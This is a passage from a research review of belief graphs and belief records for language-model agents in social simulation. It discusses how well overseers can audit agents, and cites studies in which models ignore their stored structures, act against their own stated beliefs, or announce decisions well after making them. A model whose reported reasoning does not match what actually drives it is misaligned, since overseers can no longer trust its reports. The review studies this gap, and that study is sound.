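The wildfire model comes closest to the belief graphs described at the start. It has six beliefs, such as "my home is in danger" and "I might be injured", which can strengthen or weaken each other. A language model reads what a person has just observed, and its internal representation of the text sets a score φ_i for each belief. Each pair of beliefs also has a score φ_ij. The probability of any combination of true and false beliefs is then proportional to

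exp(Σ_i φ_i(b_i) + Σ_{i<j} φ_ij(b_i, b_j))

where b_i is 1 if the person holds belief i and 0 if not. The beliefs from the previous step affect the scores for the next one, so a person who already feared for their home will tend to go on doing so. The links between beliefs seem to be fixed after training, because the formula for φ_ij doesn't include the latest observation. The probabilities change over time, but the structure is more static than the paper's title suggests.

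Chen and colleagues trained their belief-graph model on what survivors of real fires saw and did, but not on what they believed. Using Qwen3-32B as its language model, it predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether people evacuated. Without the belief graph, Qwen3-32B was right 69 percent of the time, and its scores were identical to those from giving everyone the more common answer. The comparison isn't quite fair, since only the belief-graph model was trained on the task.

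The better test used the survivors' own ratings of the six beliefs, which the researchers had kept out of training. On most of the beliefs, the model's probabilities followed these ratings more closely than any other method's did. Removing the links between beliefs barely affected how well the model recovered individual beliefs, but made it worse at recovering which beliefs rise and fall together. A graph may therefore be worth building mainly when a researcher wants to know how a change in one belief would affect another.

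Even this evidence has limits. The survivors rated their beliefs after the fire, when they knew how it had ended. Each person's beliefs respond to the fire and the warnings, but not to arguments from simulated neighbours. Scaling up would also take a lot of computation. The model processes two prompts per belief at every step, and exact calculation is practical only up to about 15 beliefs, which already allow 32,768 combinations.

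### What better agents can't fix

Li and Tao doubt that improving the agents will be enough. People's behavior depends on what they see and what the rules allow, as well as on what they think and say to one another. The same population can behave very differently under a different voting system or way of ranking posts. If a simulation leaves these out, researchers may attribute the platform's effects to the agents' conversations. Li and Tao want researchers to specify who sees what, and in what order agents act, as explicitly as they specify the agents.

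The recent simulators offer some support for this. In POSIM, a separate program decides when agents become active, partly in response to a timetable of real news events. Replacing that program with a constant rate of activity cut the correlation between simulated and real activity from 0.81 to 0.24, while removing the belief module cut it only to 0.76. In ScioMind's simulation of Australia's social media ban for young people, scripted policy events moved beliefs more than twice as much as any single agent did.

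Beliefs still matter. POSIM's posts were less realistic without them, and the scripted events in ScioMind could matter only because agents had opinions to change. But an accurate model of the resident's beliefs could still give the wrong forecast for the street cameras. If the council publishes a log on a page that nobody visits, the resident won't hear about it, and a simulation that announces the log to every agent will wrongly predict that the resident changes their mind.

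## The limits the cases share and where they differ

The table compares ten of the systems as their developers tested them, which is not always how the systems were designed. "Constrains" means a program uses the structure to determine part of the result. "Informs" means the structure only adds text to a prompt.

| System | What the structure holds | Who or what builds it | Does it change during a run? | Tested on | Constrains or informs? | Checked against people? |
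|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | Public facts | Freebase's contributors | No | General knowledge, films | Informs | No |
| REFLEX | A model's true-or-false judgements | A language model | Once, when the solver repairs it | Three question sets | Constrains the answer | No |
| Selection-Inference | Chosen premises and new conclusions | A language model, from supplied facts | Yes | Ten logic and story tasks | Constrains what the model sees | No |
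| Zep | Dated facts from conversations | A language model | Yes | Personal chats | Informs | No |
| Survey belief network | Which opinions go together | Researchers, from survey answers | No | One survey, nine groups of opinions | Informs | Yes, individual answers |
| HugAgent's interview graphs | One person's reasons | A chatbot, from an interview | Yes, during the interview | Three policy areas | Neither; they guide the questions | No, only models without the graphs |
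| ID-RAG | A character's beliefs and values | Researchers, by hand | No | One simulated election | Informs | No |
| MiroFish | People and organizations in documents | A language model and Zep | Yes | A few unrelated forecasts | Informs | Not systematically |
| Belief Engine | Arguments and one stance | A language model and a formula | Yes | Ten debate topics, recorded discussions | Constrains the stance, informs the words | Yes, final ratings |
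| Bayesian Chronicle Agents | Two totals behind one stance | A language model and a formula | Yes | One invented topic | Constrains the stance, informs the words | No |

Only two of the ten cases were checked against individual people, and neither check involved an agent that argued and changed its mind. The survey agents only answered a questionnaire, and the replay of human discussions through Belief Engine generated no text.

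Li and colleagues complained that most such structures are static, domain-specific or disconnected from live text generation, and each of these criticisms covers more than one fault.

### Three ways to be static

The table's fourth column is about content. By that standard Reasoning on Graphs, ID-RAG and the survey network are static, and the others aren't.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based Agent Memory*, distinguish knowledge memory, such as the rules of a game, from experience memory, which an agent builds up from its own interactions. Designers load knowledge memory in advance and rarely need to change it, so fixed content is often fine. The problem with ID-RAG's tested version is that it treats opinions as fixed knowledge, even though people gain and lose them through experience.

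The same survey counts even plain memory as a simple graph. A list of messages is a chain, and a vector store is a graph that links every item to every other by similarity. By this definition the Smallville characters already had a graph, so we learn very little from knowing that an agent has one. The meaning of the edges is what matters, and nobody can tell from a similarity score whether one opinion is a reason for another.

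A structure can also take in new content while its vocabulary stays fixed. Bayesian Chronicle Agents can only lean towards expanding rail or keeping the roads. If a neighbour persuades one of them that the town needs more buses, its stored belief cannot record this. Belief Engine accepts new arguments but not new questions. Yang and colleagues, who developed it, suggest tracking several sub-issues, with each argument updating the one it concerns. They leave open how to combine the sub-issues into an overall position and which data could calibrate the result.

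Another shared limit is that the rule for changing the content is fixed. Zep always prefers the newer fact. The researcher sets uptake and anchoring in Belief Engine, and stubbornness in a Bayesian Chronicle Agent, and no event in a run can change these settings. Someone who catches a neighbour lying would probably become warier of that neighbour, so letting the rule change would be more realistic. It would also make a run harder to explain afterwards, because an overseer would need a history of the rule as well as of the beliefs.

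Changes that last beyond a single run are rarer still. Feng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) survey graphs that organize tasks and teams of agents in *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents*. They find that tracking the state of a run is increasingly common in practice, but lasting evolution of the system remains limited. These aren't belief graphs, but REFLEX has a similar limit because it discards its graph after every question.

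### Domain-specific data and domain-specific design

Reasoning on Graphs and ID-RAG are tied to their domains by their design as well as their data. Moving to a new domain would require a new graph for each, plus more training for Reasoning on Graphs and new search instructions for ID-RAG.

Only the survey network's data are specific to its topics. Its factors don't help with street cameras, but factor analysis works on any survey with enough answers, so a researcher could run a new survey and derive new factors from it.

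The belief layers look the most general, since their formulas contain nothing about any topic, but the language steps around the formulas are less general. Yang and colleagues point out that people disagree about what makes a good argument on moral and political topics, and they recommend calibrating Belief Engine's scoring for each new domain. Akbar and colleagues' hand-rated comments all concern a single question. Moving either system to a new subject could take a fair amount of work, even though the formula would not need to change.

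The number of domains in the table therefore shows how widely the systems have been tested, not how widely they could be used. Bayesian Chronicle Agents would accept any pair of opposing stances, but nobody has published results for a second pair.

### Editing the structure to see whether behaviour follows

Disconnection is the easiest of the three complaints to test. A researcher edits the structure and checks whether the output changes to match.

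In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open-weight models on tasks where the model fills in a structure before it answers. In one task, the model marks a student's chemistry answer by judging each item of a rubric true or false, and the weights of the true items add up to the mark. The researchers flipped some items and asked for the mark again. Because the mark is a sum, each edit has exactly one correct result.

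The table gives averages over the twelve models. Answers count in the last column only if they fit the structure both before and after the edit.

| Task | Structure | Answer fits the model's own structure (%) | Answer also fits the edited structure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | True-or-false rubric | 63 | 46 |
| Checking claims | Yes-or-no questions | 70 | 46 |
| Checking statements about a table | Database query | 29 | 22 |
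| Predicting a program's output | Record of each variable's value | 46 | 23 |

On the claims, about a third of the answers that looked consistent didn't survive an edit.

Whether ignoring an edited record is a fault depends on the task. If someone changes a value in the program record so that it is wrong, a model that reads the code and gives the program's real output fails the test, even though its answer is right. For an agent that plays the resident, ignoring the record is plainly a failure, because the record of the resident's opinions determines which answers are right. The models also tended to follow edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix an agent by fixing its record.

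Telling the model to treat the structure as the ultimate truth helped in some cases and hurt in others. Requiring models to pass the structure to a tool that calculated the answer worked much better, and mostly shrank the gap between the two scores to under three points. Some of this improvement is automatic, since a model that only has to copy out a list has few ways to go wrong. But it also fits Moore and colleagues' finding that a belief network helped only when a program calculated with it.

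All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and the Qwen models ran without their reasoning mode. But newer models have a related problem with stored advice. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that save their experience, both as raw step-by-step histories and as short summaries and tips, and consult it in later tasks. Replacing the histories with irrelevant ones lowered performance sharply on most tasks, but replacing the summaries with irrelevant text, or even strings of symbols, usually made little difference.

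In one system that stores only summaries, removing them lowered success on all four kinds of web task, but corrupting their content had hardly any effect. The same pattern appeared with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Because these tests mostly measure success, the corrupted summaries might have changed how an agent acted without making it fail. Ignoring bad advice is also sensible. Still, a retrieved line such as "Alice is politically Conservative" looks more like a summary than a history. Platnick and colleagues compared agents with and without such lines. Changing "Conservative" to "Progressive" and reading Alice's next speech would test more directly whether the content matters.

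For graphs of facts, the evidence is mixed. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes tests that changed single edges in a toy knowledge graph and asked questions needing two steps. Models often fell back on what they had learned in training, and sometimes relied too heavily on the edited fact instead. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) reports a more reassuring result, in which GPT-4o-mini judged at least 90 percent of the system's correct answers to be based on retrieved facts. But this test didn't change any facts in the graph. As Liu and colleagues point out, a correct answer can't show by itself whether it came from the graph or from the model's memory, and a judge that finds the fact in the prompt may credit the prompt even when the model answered from memory.

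Beliefs are harder to impose than facts. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) used the Trust Game, an economics experiment in which a player sends money to a stranger, who receives three times the amount and decides how much to return. Three models first predicted how traits such as age would affect the amount sent, then played 50 characters. The larger Llama model ranked the age groups in exactly the reverse of their order in its role-play when the question was about trust in general, but the two orders matched perfectly when it was about dollars.

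Adding a model's own stated beliefs to the prompt made some models more consistent, but adding beliefs that the researchers had chosen tended to make them less consistent. This complicates social simulation, because playing a particular resident means imposing beliefs that the model may not otherwise express.

Belief Engine has the best result of this kind among the systems in the first table, because the tone of its replies closely follows changes to its stored stance. But this result only covers how favourable a reply sounds towards one proposition, and an agent in a simulated town also has to act.

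### What a belief record tells an overseer

Li and colleagues want an overseer (anyone who has to check what an agent does and why) to be able to see how the agent reached a decision, what it assumed, and how one belief led to another.

Belief Engine makes changes in an agent's stance partly traceable. If a simulated resident suddenly starts supporting the cameras, the overseer can look up which claims the program extracted, which of them stayed active, and how far each one moved the stance. The log helps the overseer distinguish a misread argument from a badly chosen setting, which need different fixes. With a plain-text agent, the overseer has only the transcript. The agent may sound more moderate because it heard a good argument, picked up its partner's tone, or drifted out of character.

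The log explains the agent's stored stance, but not everything the agent says. Belief Engine also picks arguments for the prompt, in proportion to how many are active on each side. Suppose an agent starts with three supporting seed arguments of strength 0.9, at an anchoring of 1, then hears six opposing arguments of strength 0.8, at an uptake of 0.2. Its stance is +0.48, or moderately in favour, but if the prompt has room for six arguments, two will be for the proposition and four against. If the reply then sounds doubtful, the log doesn't show whether the doubt came from the stance, the arguments or the model's training.

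Some changes in the record can't affect the wording. Bayesian Chronicle Agents turn a belief into one of nine phrases before the model sees it, and everything from just above 0.45 up to 0.55 becomes "genuinely torn and balanced". An overseer could see a belief rise from 0.46 to 0.54 while the model kept receiving the same phrase.

Akbar and colleagues checked that agents' descriptions of themselves matched their stored beliefs. In every round, each agent separately rated its own stance from 0 to 100, and the ratings correlated with the stored beliefs at 0.98 or 0.99. The rating prompt presumably included the phrase describing the agent's stance, in which case the model only had to turn that phrase back into a number.

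Acting on a belief is a harder test than reporting it. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies one small model, gpt-oss-20b, as it moves around a text map to fetch a key and reach a goal. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway. The model's preferred move changed 682 times while it reasoned, but only 14 of those changes coincided with any of its six reports about its surroundings going from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

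The model's written reasoning had far more influence. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the second-choice move was correct, the model's preference usually switched. It still switched in 62.5 percent of cases where the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95. But the reasoning is a poor guide to when the model made its choice. When the text announced a decision, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

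An overseer could try to read the model's internal state instead. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes to decode a language model's beliefs about things like an opponent's strategy or secret card. Probes are simple statistical models that estimate a hidden quantity from a network's internal activity. In four of five comparisons, the decoded beliefs were more accurate than those the language models stated. But the language models used these beliefs poorly. In simple repeated games, playing the best reply to the decoded belief would have scored higher than the model's own play about 95 percent of the time. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' moves a lot but didn't reliably raise their scores.

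A belief layer stores its own number and doesn't read any of this internal information. If the model's estimate drifts from that number, the log won't show it.

### Does hand-built structure lose value as models improve?

Tim Kellogg's essay *Knowledge Graphs* (2026) bases the case against graphs on "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. In Kellogg's summary, the AI methods that work best are those that improve as computing power grows. Kellogg applies a similar test to agents, asking whether an agent becomes twice as good when a new model is twice as good, but admits that this isn't quite what Sutton meant.

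An agent built around a hand-made graph will often fail that test. Experts have to decide in advance which kinds of things and relations matter, so the graph can include only what they thought of, and it omits much of that too. Meanwhile, the models improve without any effort from the graph's designers. A newer model knows more of the facts, needs less help with reasoning, and can pick up details that the graph has no category for.

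A good deal of evidence supports this view. Reasoning models now do much of what Selection-Inference added, and Murphy's forecasting agent got worse when a formula replaced the model's own judgement. Somov and colleagues' programming task suggests that better models may stop using the structure, which would be more damaging. The smallest Qwen model's answers matched its own record of the program 26 percent of the time and the edited record just as often. The largest model's answers matched its own record 74 percent of the time and the edited record 17 percent of the time. If opinions work the same way, a strong enough model could read the resident's interview and predict their reaction better than any formula with two settings, and the belief graph would be unnecessary.

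But opinions may not work the same way. In the chemistry marking, where the mark depends on the rubric, the same two models followed the edits 26 and 83 percent of the time. A resident's private reasons are more like the rubric than the program, because the model has no other source for them. The model could still take those reasons straight from the interview, so this supports keeping a record, though not necessarily a graph.

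The objection also applies to some systems more than others. A language model writes the graphs in Zep, REFLEX and HugAgent's interviews, so those graphs should improve when the model does. In the belief layers, the hand-built part is the update formula, which a better model won't improve.

Kellogg defends graphs by arguing that current models are bad at being systematic. A model asked for every instance of something tends to give a somewhat different list each time. Ordinary code can go through every item in a graph, and it is much cheaper to run than a model. One of Kellogg's examples, a hacking tool called ARTEX, keeps a graph of a target's computers and services so that it can try every possible weakness on each. Another, a graph of AI news, let an agent pick out reports that conflicted with what the graph already contained. Kellogg had tried to do such things with plain text, but found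 that explaining what counts as surprising took so many instructions that it amounted to designing a graph anyway.

This is a defence of graphs on performance and cost, and better models could weaken it. Kellogg isn't sure whether they will.

Control and audit are separate goals from accuracy, and an accurate simulation doesn't automatically provide them. Even if a model predicted every resident's reaction to the public log perfectly, a researcher might still want to know what would happen if residents were half as open to argument. For that, the simulation needs a setting that the researcher can halve. The researcher could ask the model to play more stubborn residents, but nobody could say how much more stubborn they had become. A resident who feels misrepresented would also want to know which of their remarks the prediction rests on, and they couldn't learn that from the prediction alone,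 even if it were correct.

*OntoKG-EQ* (2026) cites a similar argument from Sequeda and colleagues about knowledge graphs in business. A graph gives people a formal way to check a query a model has written, a basis for explaining the result, and access to data that someone is responsible for. A better model doesn't make any of these less useful, although people may bother with them less.

The reply works only if the agent's behaviour depends on the structure. Otherwise the overseer may be auditing a document the agent did not use, and the editing tests suggest this is a serious risk whenever the structure is just more text in the prompt. Control can also reduce accuracy, as it did for Murphy. That may be acceptable in an experiment about how stubbornness affects a debate, where the researcher is choosing the assumptions anyway, but it is harder to accept when a council wants to know what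 its residents will think.
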